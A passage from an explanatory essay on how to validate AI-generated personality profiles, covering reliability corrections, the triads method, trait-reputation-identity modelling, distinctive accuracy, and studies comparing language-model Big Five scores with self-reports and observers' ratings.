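Random error has the opposite effect and makes sources appear to agree less than they should. Charles Spearman showed how to correct for it in 1904, according to Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. The relationship is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Researchers estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose an AI profile has a reliability of .90 and the questionnaire is the two-item measure from the first section, with a reliability of .46. A perfectly accurate profile would correlate with it at only √(.90 × .46) = .64. With the ten-item measure, whose reliability is .81, the maximum is .85. An observed correlation of .45 becomes .70 after correction with the short questionnaire and .53 with the long one.

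The corrected correlation depends on accurate reliability estimates. In *Friends Know Us Even When They Are Different From Us*, Körner and Schütz had 190 pairs of friends rate themselves and each other with two items per trait. For extraversion, self-ratings and friends' ratings correlated at .65, and the reliabilities were .77 and .76, which gives a plausible corrected value of .85. For agreeableness, the correlation was .45 and the reliabilities were .35 and .33, which gives 1.32, an impossible value because correlations can't exceed 1. The reliability estimates were probably too low because the team based them on how closely the two items matched, and items that cover different parts of a broad trait needn't match closely.

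Schumacker also cautions in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction doesn't improve a measure or its predictions, and that corrected correlations aren't directly comparable with uncorrected ones. A company that reports a corrected correlation of .70 may have the same product as one that reports an uncorrected .45.

The correction also does not remove systematic errors. *What Personality Scales Measure* describes biases that come from people's own theories of which traits go together, and *Using multi-method data for more accurate research findings* estimates that bias and random error make up about half of the variance in trait scores from a single method. If two sources share a bias, dividing by the reliabilities inflates the agreement caused by that bias along with the real agreement.

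### Estimating accuracy from three sources

With three sources, researchers can estimate how closely each one follows the truth without observing the truth. Nutrition researchers use this approach because they can't spend months watching what people eat. *Applying the triads method in the validation of dietary intake using biomarkers* (Yokota, Miyazaki and Ito) reviews studies that compared a food questionnaire, a more detailed record of what people ate, and a biological marker such as the level of a vitamin in the blood.

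The method treats each score as a mixture of truth and error. With all scores on a common scale (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), this means

score = v × truth + error

Here v is the source's validity, its correlation with the truth. Suppose the errors of sources A, B and C are unrelated to the truth and to one another. Then A and B agree only to the extent that both follow the truth, and their correlation is the product of their validities:

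r_AB = v_A × v_B

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying r_AB by r_AC and dividing by r_BC cancels v_B and v_C and leaves the square of v_A. Therefore

v_A = √(r_AB × r_AC / r_BC)

In the matrix, the correlations for orderliness are .40 between self and friend, .45 between self and AI, and .30 between friend and AI. The validity of the self-rating is therefore √(.40 × .45 / .30) = .77. The same calculation gives .58 for the AI and .52 for the friend, so self-report appears to be easily the best source, and the AI slightly better than the friend.

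Now suppose that .15 of the agreement between self and AI is shared error, because the AI read the user's own descriptions of themselves. Only .30 of their correlation then reflects the truth, and the estimates change considerably:

| Source | Validity if errors are independent | Validity if .15 of self-AI agreement is shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Self | .77 | .63 |
| Friend | .52 | .63 |
| AI | .58 | .47 |

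The friend is now as accurate as the person, and the AI is the weakest source. With three correlations and three unknown validities, the formula fits both cases equally well, so we can't tell from the correlations which column is right.

A fourth source can expose the problem. Suppose researchers also have a record of missed deadlines, reversed so that a high score means orderly, whose errors are independent of the other sources' errors. It correlates at .32 with the self-rating, .32 with the friend's rating and .24 with the AI's. The researchers can then estimate the validity of self-report from different sets of three sources. The estimate is .63 from self, friend and record, and .77 from self, AI and record. It rises whenever self and AI appear together, which suggests that those two share an error.

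The estimates also need large samples, and even 100 people is often too few for a precise estimate. In a study of that size, a correlation of .30 between friend and AI is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .11 to .47. The self-rating's validity would be .62 if the true value were .47, and an impossible 1.28 if it were .11. Yokota and colleagues cite a validity of 1.66 for a questionnaire on vitamin B12, and Ocké and Kaaks (1997) had the same problem with data from a large European study of diet and cancer. The studies in the review had 27 to 161 participants.

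Some nutrition researchers report a range instead. They use the three-source estimate as the upper limit, because shared error usually inflates it, and the questionnaire's correlation with the biological marker as the lower limit. If we treat the friend as the marker, the AI's validity lies between .30 and .58. This range is wide, but it includes the .47 from the shared-error case.

### The trait-reputation-identity model

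The three-source formula treats everything outside the common view as error. Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly proposed a model in 2016 that divides people's ratings more finely. Its "trait" component is what the person and the informants agree on. "Identity" is what only the person believes, and "reputation" is what the informants believe and the person does not. In simplified form,

self-rating = trait + identity + random error

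informant's rating = trait + reputation + random error

Researchers need at least two informants per person. With only one, they can't tell a reputation from a single friend's opinion.

*What defines Traits, Reputations, and Identity?* (Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to two samples, one with 664 people and 1,615 informants and the other with 478 people and 1,434 informants. The European Journal of Personality's *Interview with Anne Wiedenroth* reports that people and informants agreed more on visible behaviour, such as yelling at others, and on feelings, such as often being blue. Views that only the person held were more common for thoughts and for things others can't easily see, such as a dislike of poetry. The results for reputation were less clear. Very few of the questionnaire items mainly concerned desires, so the study offers little guidance on motives.

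Researchers could add an AI profile to this model as another rater. If its scores follow the identity component, the AI is probably repeating the user's self-image. The .15 of shared error in the earlier example would be part of this component. If the scores follow the reputation component, the AI has picked up something that friends see and the user doesn't. That would support a profile that calls a user disorganised when the user denies it, provided the friends hadn't influenced the AI.

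The names of the components can mislead. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* (Tan, Trenkenschuh and colleagues, 2024) notes that many models define accuracy as what self-ratings and informants' ratings share. But people can share a mistake, and a belief that only one person holds can be correct. In Vazire's laboratory study, people judged their own anxiety more accurately than their friends judged it, so this model's identity component includes some accurate self-knowledge.

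Reputation can also matter in its own right. *A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance* used the model with 422 South Korean cadets to examine why observers predict performance better than people do themselves. Observers may see the trait more clearly, notice how people adapt their behaviour to situations, or leave out inner qualities that people never act on. The smaller study by Connelly and Hülsheger in the previous section favours the first explanation.

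### True correlations between traits

Other researchers use two sources to estimate how strongly two attributes are related, free of either source's bias. Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024), in *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, studied 20,886 Estonian adults, each of whom had one informant. For two attributes x and y, the team correlated the person's rating of x with the informant's rating of y, and the reverse. Neither correlation can come from one rater's halo, because each involves two raters. Both are too low, however, because the raters don't fully agree about either attribute. The team corrected for this by dividing by the agreement on each attribute:

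true r = √[(r of self x with informant y × r of informant x with self y) / (r of self x with informant x × r of self y with informant y)]

One test used pairs of statements that measure nearly the same thing, such as keeping promises and breaking them. Their estimated true correlation was as high as .97 in absolute value, close to the 1 that a successful method should give. Three items about life satisfaction correlated at about .50 within a single rater's answers and at about .75 by the new method. Personality items predicted overall life satisfaction with a correlation of .80 to .90. In ordinary studies, broad traits explain about 30% of the differences in life satisfaction, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .55.

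The formula can also detect a halo in an AI profile. In the matrix above, the self-ratings and friend's ratings imply a true correlation between orderliness and kindness of √[(.15 × .10) / (.40 × .35)] = .33. The AI's scores for the two traits correlate at .50. Random error should have made that correlation lower than .33, so the AI's scores overstate how closely the traits are linked.

Mõttus and colleagues assume that the person and the informant don't share biases, a strong assumption given that 56% of the informants were partners or spouses. The estimate would be too high if a couple's ratings of one partner shared a halo effect, and too low if the couple shared a mistake about one trait, because that would inflate their agreement on it. Replacing the informant with an AI that has read the person's own words would make the assumption even harder to defend.

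### Distinctive accuracy

The correlations so far compare many people on one trait. Researchers can also test whether a whole profile fits one person by correlating its scores with that person's scores across many attributes. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* examines both kinds of agreement in samples that include 2,658 Estonians and people who knew them well.

A profile can fit a person well simply because people are alike. Most people are more kind than dishonest, for example. Suppose a user's true scores on six attributes, and those of the average person, are as follows:

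| Attribute | Average person | This user |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Orderly | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Curious | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Talkative | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Anxious | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Dishonest | 1.7 | 1.6 |

If an assistant gave everybody the average scores without reading anything they wrote, those scores would still correlate at .74 with this user's profile. They would miss the user's most distinctive trait, disorganisation.

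In another paper in 1955, Cronbach explained that a single accuracy score mixes a judge's habit of rating high or low, their knowledge of people in general, and their knowledge of the individual. Cronbach and Meehl used this argument against "empathy" tests, in which a judge met someone briefly and then predicted their answers to a questionnaire. The scores depended partly on how the judge saw everyone, so they were not evidence of insight into that person.

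Distinctive accuracy is how well a profile captures the ways in which a person differs from the average. The psychologist Jeremy Biesanz's social accuracy model estimates it with a regression across attributes:

profile score = constant + D × (person's score − average score) + N × average score + error

D measures distinctive accuracy, and N measures how closely the profile follows the average person. The assistant that gives everybody the average profile has an N of 1 and a D of 0. To have a positive D for the user above, a profile must tend to rate them below average on traits where they are below average, such as orderliness, and above average where they are above it. Flattery also tends to raise N, because the average person's description is mostly favourable. For the person's scores in the formula, pooled ratings by the person and several informants are a better choice than self-report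 alone.

A simpler check is to correlate each profile with its own user's scores and then with the scores of randomly chosen other people. If the average correlation is .80 for the profile's own user and .72 for the others, most of the apparent fit comes from what people have in common. Randomly reassigning profiles to users many times shows how often a gap that large would arise by chance. Some of the gap may come from guesses based on age, sex or occupation, so the comparison group should match the user on these.

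The same idea improves tests in which users judge their own profiles. Researchers can show each user two profiles and ask which one is theirs, instead of asking whether a single profile seems accurate. If the profiles were interchangeable, users would choose correctly about 50% of the time. Even a perfect score would rest on self-report.

### The assumptions most likely to fail

The assumption that errors are independent is the weakest one for AI profiles. Yokota and colleagues say that errors in food questionnaires and dietary recalls are usually correlated because both depend on what people remember and choose to report. An AI that reads chats is in much the same position, because many of its clues are things the user chose to say. Using several AI models doesn't solve the problem, since they may all misread the same joke or apply the same stereotype. Counting them as separate sources would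 then make a shared mistake look like confirmation.

The sources may also describe different parts of a person's life. An AI's ratings might be based on how the person writes when they need help, while a friend's are based on how they behave at dinner. The person knows both, so their self-ratings may correlate fairly well with each of the other sources even though the friend and the AI hardly agree. In the three-source formula, a low friend-AI correlation raises the estimated validity of self-report. Self-report would then look accurate partly because it covers more of the person's life.

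Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree and regarded agreement between very different methods as the best evidence of validity. An AI profile should therefore be compared with ratings from informants who haven't read the chats and with a record of behaviour that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Researchers can also delete the sentences in which users describe themselves and run the AI again. If agreement between the AI and self-report on orderliness falls from .45 to .30, up to .15 of it may have been shared error from those sentences, but the figure could be lower because some of the deleted self-descriptions will have been true.

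## Comparing AI profiles with the person's own answers

Correlations between AI profiles and people's own questionnaire answers range from slightly below zero to about .7. Much of this spread depends on what people were writing or talking about. Even a high correlation is hard to interpret, because the same person supplies both the text and the answers.

### How a language model scores a person

Researchers give the model a text and an instruction, called a prompt, which may tell it to fill in a personality questionnaire as the writer of the text would. If the user in the opening example has written that they missed another tax deadline because they couldn't find the receipts, the model might give 2 out of 5 for an item about keeping things in order. The researchers then average the model's answers to all the conscientiousness items, as they would for a human respondent. Wright and colleagues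 used this method. Other researchers skip the items and ask for one score per trait. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had GPT-4 read a conversation and rate the user on each of the Big Five with a whole number from 1 to 5.

Both methods are zero-shot if the prompt contains no examples of other people's texts labeled with those people's scores. The model then relies on what it learned about language and personality in its general training. Researchers can instead fine-tune the model by training it further on texts by people whose questionnaire scores they know.

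A model may score the same text differently each time, so researchers often average several runs. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) ran two models ten times each on people's Facebook posts. A single run of GPT-4o had a reliability of .64 to .89, depending on the trait and the year of the posts, while the average of ten runs reached about .95 or more. Researchers can also average across models. Wright and colleagues used seven models, and the average of the models' scores agreed most closely with self-report. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that every run or every model makes.

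### Diaries, interviews and everyday writing

Short, spontaneous recordings have given some of the best zero-shot results. Wright and colleagues studied two samples totaling more than 160 people. The AI scores agreed with self-report about as well as, or better than, other measures had in earlier research, including machine learning models built for the task and ratings by people who knew the person.

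In announcing these results, the University of Michigan suggested that AI might understand people even better than their close friends and family do. The university acknowledged that the study did not collect ratings from friends or family, so the comparison relies on figures from other research. The comparison also measures agreement with self-report. An AI that copied people's self-ratings exactly would beat their friends, even on traits such as intelligence, which friends judge better than people judge themselves.

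Wright and colleagues also found that the AI scores predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. These links are evidence that the scores contain useful information, but not necessarily about lasting traits. Someone going through a bad month may talk about it in a diary and report more stress in the same weeks.

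*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the video diaries, scored mental health problems instead of the Big Five. Each day for two or three weeks, 108 adults spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event. The average participant recorded 15 entries of about 120 words each, about 1,800 words in total. Six models rated each entry from 0 to 100 on five kinds of problem, such as negative affectivity (a tendency towards distress) and antagonism. The models' averaged scores correlated with the participants' daily self-ratings at .42 on average, and at .32 to .61 for the individual problems. In earlier research, self-ratings and informants' ratings of such problems correlated at .43 to .45.

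The diaries and the daily self-ratings covered the same days. When the team compared the AI scores with a questionnaire participants completed at the start of the study, the average correlation fell to .28. Differences between the two questionnaires may explain part of the drop. Even so, the AI scores matched people's accounts of the past few weeks better than their descriptions of what they are like in general, which is what a trait profile is supposed to capture.

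Interviews have given much weaker results. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* and adds a fourth model. Of the 555 interviewees, 518 had complete questionnaires. The highest correlation was .27, for the single item "tends to be lazy", and the highest for a whole trait was .25, for conscientiousness. GPT-4.1 mini's trait scores were highly repeatable, however, with reliability between .81 and 1.00 when the team ran it three times on 50 of the interviews.

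The way the team prepared the text could have contributed to the poor results. They removed punctuation and a standard list of common words that includes "not", so "I was not nervous" would have become "nervous". But when Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues later gave GPT-5 mini the interviews in conversational form, its highest correlation was only .16 (*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, 2026).

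Correlations for writing that people produced for other purposes tend to fall between those for the diaries and those for the interviews. Peters and Matz's *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reported an average correlation of .29 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook status updates. Marengo and colleagues found lower correlations, .13 to .23, for 1,214 Italian Facebook users. They controlled for age and sex, which removed any accuracy that came from guessing, for example, that young women are more anxious. Piastra and Catellani's *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (2025) tested GPT-4o on the Twitter messages of 294 people and on 2,347 essays in which psychology students wrote down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. The correlations were .24 to .28 for the essays but varied widely for the Twitter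 messages.

### Chats with an assistant

Evidence from chats is the most relevant to an assistant that profiles its users. In February 2024 Peters and colleagues had 566 Americans send 15 messages each to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and then complete a 60-item questionnaire. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the chatbot. One acted as a helpful assistant, and another tried to get to know the user. A third also steered the conversation towards the Big Five traits, with instructions to hide that it was assessing the user.

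Personality scores from the helpful assistant had an average correlation of .12 with users' self-reports, compared with .22 for the version that got to know the user and .44 for the version that sought information about personality. At these correlations, the helpful assistant's scores would put two random users in the same order as their self-reports 54% of the time, and the personality-seeking version's scores would do so 65% of the time. Users found the personality-seeking conversations about as natural and pleasant as those in which the chatbot got to know them.

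People who need help may reveal more than participants who chat because a study requires it. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, therefore collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort users into three levels on each trait. It did better than chance for several combinations of trait and chat topic. For extraversion, in chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, the model classified about 48% of cases correctly.

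In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, by contrast, the chatbot asked 20 questions chosen to bring out the Big Five traits, four for each, and its profiles correlated with participants' own answers at .38 to .58. With only 33 participants, the correlation of .38 is compatible with a true value from about .04 to .64.

The table gives the zero-shot correlations by trait. The figures for Peters and colleagues are averages over two groups of participants, one told to have a natural conversation and the other to use the chatbot as they liked.

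| Study and text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: interviews, GPT-5 mini | −.03 | .16 | −.09 | .07 | −.03 |
| Marengo and colleagues: Facebook posts | .20 | .17 | .23 | .14 | .13 |
| Piastra and Catellani: essays | .27 | .26 | .28 | .24 | .28 |
| Piastra and Catellani: Twitter messages | −.04 | .20 | .13 | .09 | .26 |
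| Peters and colleagues: helpful assistant | .11 | .03 | .09 | .20 | .16 |
| Peters and colleagues: getting to know the user | .24 | .15 | .19 | .27 | .24 |
| Peters and colleagues: seeking personality information | .41 | .35 | .54 | .36 | .55 |
| *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*: guided conversation | .46 | .42 | .58 | .38 | .44 |

No trait is consistently the easiest to infer. Extraversion has the highest correlation in some rows, as one might expect of a visible trait, but one of the lowest in others.

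### Why the results differ

The subject of the text seems to matter most. Peters and colleagues kept the model, questionnaire and population the same and still found a nearly fourfold difference between chatbots that asked different questions. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found the same with written answers. Questions designed to bring out a trait worked better than general ones because people's answers contained more information about that trait.

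A text may also contain plenty of information that doesn't reflect the person's lasting traits. One of Zhu and colleagues' interviewees described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and friends. The model rated the interviewee's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the interviewee's own answer was 2.0. The researchers suspect that the model mistook an unusually busy week for a lasting tendency. A two-week diary covers more occasions than one interview, which may help explain why the diaries did better.

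Longer excerpts improved the correlations up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below .06. With the first 1,000 words, they rose to as much as .22, but the full interviews, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, brought no further improvement. The interviews were longer than Ringwald and colleagues' diaries, so a shortage of words cannot explain why the interviews gave weaker results.

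An unreliable questionnaire lowers the correlation even if the profile is accurate. Zhu and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire whose reliability ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. By the formula in the previous section, a perfectly accurate profile would have correlated with it at .66 to .83, far above anything GPT-5 mini achieved. Marengo and colleagues also used a ten-item questionnaire, and correcting for its unreliability raised their correlations only to between .18 and .31. Peters and colleagues' helpful assistant did badly even against a much longer questionnaire.

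Correlations also shrink when the people in a sample are alike, which statisticians call restriction of range. Suppose a profile correlates at r with self-report in the general population, and self-reports in the sample vary only u times as much. The expected correlation in the sample is then roughly

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If a correlation is .40 in the population and scores in the sample vary half as much, the correlation in the sample falls to .21. This may have affected Piastra and Catellani's results for openness on Twitter. Most of the users described themselves as open, and GPT-4o also rated them as open, so its scores were close to theirs. But the correlation between the two sets of scores was −.04, so the model's scores did not show which users rated themselves as more open than others.

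Changes to the prompt have made little difference. Piastra and Catellani added trait descriptions and lists of questionnaire items, with almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step before scoring, which did not consistently help and reduced agreement between the models. The choice of model matters somewhat more. GPT-5 did best of the six models in Ringwald and colleagues' study, but on the interviews GPT-5 mini did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may detect clues that the older ones missed, but they still can't recover information that the text doesn't contain.

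### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually raises agreement with self-report. In Chawota and colleagues' large sample, every method showed some validity, but zero-shot scoring did worst and fine-tuned models did best. When the team trained models to predict ratings of the written answers instead of the writers' questionnaire scores, the correlations averaged .83. A model can therefore learn to judge what a text conveys about its writer, but the harder problem is that the questionnaire conveys something different.

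The largest gain appears in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study of the interviews. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice on four-fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest, about 104 people. In the better run for each trait, conscientiousness reached .72, agreeableness .63 and neuroticism .42. Extraversion was .39 in one run and .17 in the other, and openness was slightly negative in both.

These figures need confirmation, because an earlier analysis of the same interviews found much lower correlations. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), every correlation was below .26, even for models trained on the questionnaire scores. Both papers tested a method in which an OpenAI model turns each interview into a list of numbers and a regression uses them to predict the traits. In the later paper, this method reached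 .48 for conscientiousness. Chance could account for part of the difference, since each paper used a single small test group.

The high figures may also reflect the make-up of the sample. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and many of the questions differed between studies. A model could learn to identify a firefighter's interview and predict the average firefighter's score. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, this would raise the correlation even if the predictions did not distinguish between people in the same group.

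Training the regression on more people did not improve it, which fits this explanation. Its average correlation was .31 when trained on 82 people and .27 when trained on 414. A model needs few examples to tell firefighters from students, but it should need many to learn subtle signs of personality. The researchers instead suggest that they may not have tuned the regression well enough. Calculating the correlations separately within each group would show which explanation is right.

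Even if the high figures hold up, their meaning is limited. Zhu and colleagues describe such scores as predictions of how people will rate themselves, not as direct measurements of personality.

### What agreement with self-report leaves open

People also present themselves in the text an AI reads, so the AI's profile may agree with self-report partly because both contain the same errors. Ringwald and colleagues found signs that people can present themselves even more favourably in a diary than in a questionnaire. The AI scores for antagonism were linked with a more agreeable, less narcissistic and less impulsive personality than self-ratings of antagonism were. The researchers conclude that people will admit to bad behaviour when a questionnaire asks about it, but seldom bring it up themselves. An AI assistant depends on what users choose to mention, so it may miss such behaviour too.

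The same study shows that a profile can agree with self-report without being accurate. AI scores and self-ratings of antagonism correlated at .32 or more, but neither clearly correlated with ratings trainee psychologists made after clinical interviews. This could be because the AI scores and self-ratings shared errors, or because the interview ratings were poor. The evidence is better for negative affectivity, because the AI scores also correlated with the interviewers' ratings at .54.

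A chatbot that asks users about their personality is in effect giving them a questionnaire. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, the chatbot asked users whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Someone who answers "call a friend" has given much the same information as someone who ticks "sociable" on a form. The chatbot can ask for examples and follow up on vague answers, which may make it a better questionnaire. But a high correlation between the chatbot's profile and the person's questionnaire scores mainly shows that people describe themselves consistently.

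The chats with the lowest agreement may be the most useful for checking self-report. When Peters and colleagues' chatbot acted as a plain assistant, users had less reason to describe themselves, so its scores probably depended less on how they saw themselves. A correlation of .12 could mean that GPT-4's scores reflected almost nothing about the users, or that they reflected things the questionnaires left out. The first explanation seems more likely after 15 messages, but the second can't be ruled out using self-report alone.

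Comparing models with one another doesn't show whether the AI profile or the self-report is right either. In Marengo and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of extraversion correlated with self-report at .21 and GPT-4o's at .22. If self-reports were perfectly accurate and the two models made unrelated errors, the models' ratings would correlate with each other at only about .05 (.21 × .22). They correlated at .83. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that both models detect real clues to personality. The models may have noticed sociable habits that the users overlooked, but they may also have shared a mistaken assumption, such as that anyone who posts cheerful party photos is an extravert.

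### Scores based on too little text

A language model asked for a score will usually give one, even with very little evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 mini rated more than 200 people as highly open from just the first 100 words of each interview, whereas only about 50 had rated themselves that way.

Asking the model how confident it is has not solved this problem. Piastra and Catellani had GPT-4o rate its confidence in each score from 0 to 1. For the Twitter users, its average confidence was .79 for openness, where its scores were unrelated to self-report, and .70 for neuroticism, where they correlated with self-report at .27. On the essays, it was more confident when it gave higher scores, but those scores were less accurate. So if an assistant gives a confidence rating of 80% that a user is disorganised, the rating is not a reliable guide to the chance that it is right.

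Running the model again on the same text can also give false reassurance. Marengo and colleagues got almost identical average scores when they repeated the process on one year's posts. But scores from one year's posts correlated only .44 to .60 with scores from the next, even after averaging the two models' scores. Some users will have changed, but traits are fairly stable over a year, so much of the difference probably came from what people happened to post. A better test of whether an assistant has enough text is to divide a user's chats into two sets, profile each separately and see whether the results match.

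Scores can also be too high or too low for nearly everyone, which a correlation doesn't reveal. Peters and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated users' neuroticism about one and a half points below their own ratings on a five-point scale. The ranking of users could still be partly right, but describing each low scorer as calm would often contradict their own answers.

### Why users accept their profiles

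If developers skip the questionnaire and ask users whether the profile fits, the answers are weak evidence of its accuracy. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed why in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what appeared to be an individual description based on the results. They all received the same text, which he had taken largely from an astrology book. It told them, for example, that they tended to be critical of themselves and had unused abilities. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

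Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. Such statements seem personal but apply to almost everyone, and readers can easily think of occasions that confirm them. An AI profile can be even more convincing if it mentions real details from the chats. A user who recognises an argument they had with their landlord may also accept the claim that they fear conflict, even though the AI only inferred the fear.

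Users in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* rated their AI scores and questionnaire scores as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5 for each trait. Yet the two sets of scores correlated only moderately, and their averages differed significantly for extraversion and agreeableness. Users who considered one set accurate also tended to consider the other accurate, which suggests that some people are easier to satisfy. Forer's explanation applies only in part, because these users saw numerical scores instead of vague descriptions. But a score of 60 out of 100 for agreeableness is also easy to accept if the user has no clear idea what 50 or 70 would look like. The study did not ask users to tell their own scores from a stranger's, so the scores they approved might have satisfied many other people too.

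## Comparing AI profiles with other people's ratings

A profile that agrees with a person's own answers may only reflect their self-image. Other people's ratings are one way to check this, and computer scores usually agree better with those ratings than with self-report. But most raters in this research are strangers who watched the same recording that the computer analysed, so their ratings and the computer's scores may agree only because both are based on that recording, whether or not they are accurate.

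### One kind of program, two criteria

Much of the evidence comes from recruitment. Many employers ask applicants to record answers to set questions alone on a webcam, then use software to score the recordings. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained some versions of this kind of program to predict how interviewees rated themselves on the Big Five, and others to predict how "interviewers" rated them. These interviewers were doctoral students and undergraduate assistants who watched the videos and never spoke to the interviewees.

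The team collected three samples of mock interviews with a total of 1,073 online workers and undergraduates. Software measured what people said, how they sounded, and how they moved their faces and heads. The team then used regression to find which measurements went with high or low ratings. They tested each resulting model on people it had not been trained on, both in the same sample and in the other samples, where the questions were different. Another 99 students did the same interview twice, 16 days apart on average.

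The first three rows of the table compare each program's output with the kind of rating it learned to predict. All figures are averages across traits.

| Correlation | Trained on self-report | Trained on interviewers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same questions | .12 | .40 |
| Different traits, same questions | .08 | .20 |
| Same trait, new questions | .07 | .37 |
| Scores from two interviews with the same person | .46 | .50 |

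With new questions, the programs trained on interviewers' ratings would put two random people in the same order as the interviewers 62% of the time. The programs trained on self-reports would match the order given by people's own answers 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Training on interviewers' ratings worked best for extraversion (.64 with new questions) and worst for emotional stability (.21).

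The programs trained on self-reports scored people nearly as consistently as the others, even though their scores had little to do with self-reports. In a harder test, Hickman and colleagues had one program score the first interview and a program trained on a different sample score the second. For extraversion, the two sets of scores correlated at .66 when both programs were trained on interviewers' ratings and at .02 when both were trained on self-reports. For emotional stability, the correlation was only .05 even when both were trained on interviewers' ratings.

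The self-reports were more reliable than the interviewers' ratings, so noise in the questionnaires does not explain the gap. Correcting for unreliability raises the interviewer-trained average to about .49 and leaves the self-trained one near .1. Sample size may explain part of the gap, because one set of self-trained programs learned from only 170 people. Hickman and colleagues cite earlier programs that reached .38 after learning from the Facebook posts and self-reports of nearly 70,000 people. People's words do contain information about how they see themselves, but extracting it takes far more data.

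The team compared only the programs trained on interviewers' ratings with academic results, so the study doesn't establish which training criterion predicts grades better. These programs' conscientiousness scores correlated with school grades at .09 to .21 and with college grades at −.05 to .11. In one student sample, adding the programs' scores to self-ratings and interviewers' ratings improved the prediction of school grades and SAT maths results, but explained only 2 to 7 percentage points more of the variation between students. In the other sample, no improvement was clearly more than chance.

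### From trained programs to language models

Programs like these need hundreds of rated interviews before they can score anyone. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested a ready-made product, IBM's Watson Personality Insights, in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* and found little reason to trust it. They found no evidence of validity for extraversion or conscientiousness, and the correlations for neuroticism were in the wrong direction.

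Language models can score an interview without being trained on self-ratings or observers' ratings. This makes the comparison between the two criteria fairer, because a program trained on observers' ratings has an obvious reason to agree with observers. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (2024), Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 transcripts of 685 people's mock interviews for a management traineeship. Four of the eight questions were meant to bring out extraversion and the other four conscientiousness. Four trained observers rated each person from the video, and the participants rated themselves.

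The researchers measured agreement with R², the share of the variation between people that a model's scores explain. Their version also penalises scores that are too high or too low overall. It falls below zero if the model's scores are less accurate than giving everyone the average score.

| R² | Extraversion: observers | Extraversion: self | Conscientiousness: observers | Conscientiousness: self |
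|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .53 | .18 | .11 | below 0 |
| Model trained on these interviews | .36 | .09 | .23 | .03 |

GPT-4 agreed much more with the observers than with the participants, so training on observers' ratings cannot fully explain such a gap. An R² of .53 implies a correlation of at least .73. GPT-4 did better than a model trained on these interviews on extraversion, but not on conscientiousness.

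The observers knew which aspect of a trait, such as diligence or organisation, each question was meant to bring out. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same information, the R² between its conscientiousness ratings and the observers' rose from .11 to about .41. Its agreement with self-report also improved, so the information did more than help it imitate the observers.

GPT-4 was poor at judging how well people had performed in the interview. Its ratings were very stable, correlating at .85 when 145 people repeated the interview at least seven months later. But they matched professional recruiters' judgements less well than giving everyone the average score would have. One reason was that GPT-4 was lenient, giving many candidates similar, high scores. *Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models for text-based Personality Assessment* (2026) describes a method meant to correct this leniency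 in personality ratings, in which several models first sort each person into a broad category and then choose a score within it. The method outperformed medium-sized open models but only matched GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

*Beyond traditional interviews* (2024) reports a similar gap for a trained model and 710 participants. The model accounted for 32% of the differences in observers' ratings of extraversion and conscientiousness, compared with 12% for self-ratings. This study also used eight questions on the same two traits and a retest after seven months. The two studies probably share many participants, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

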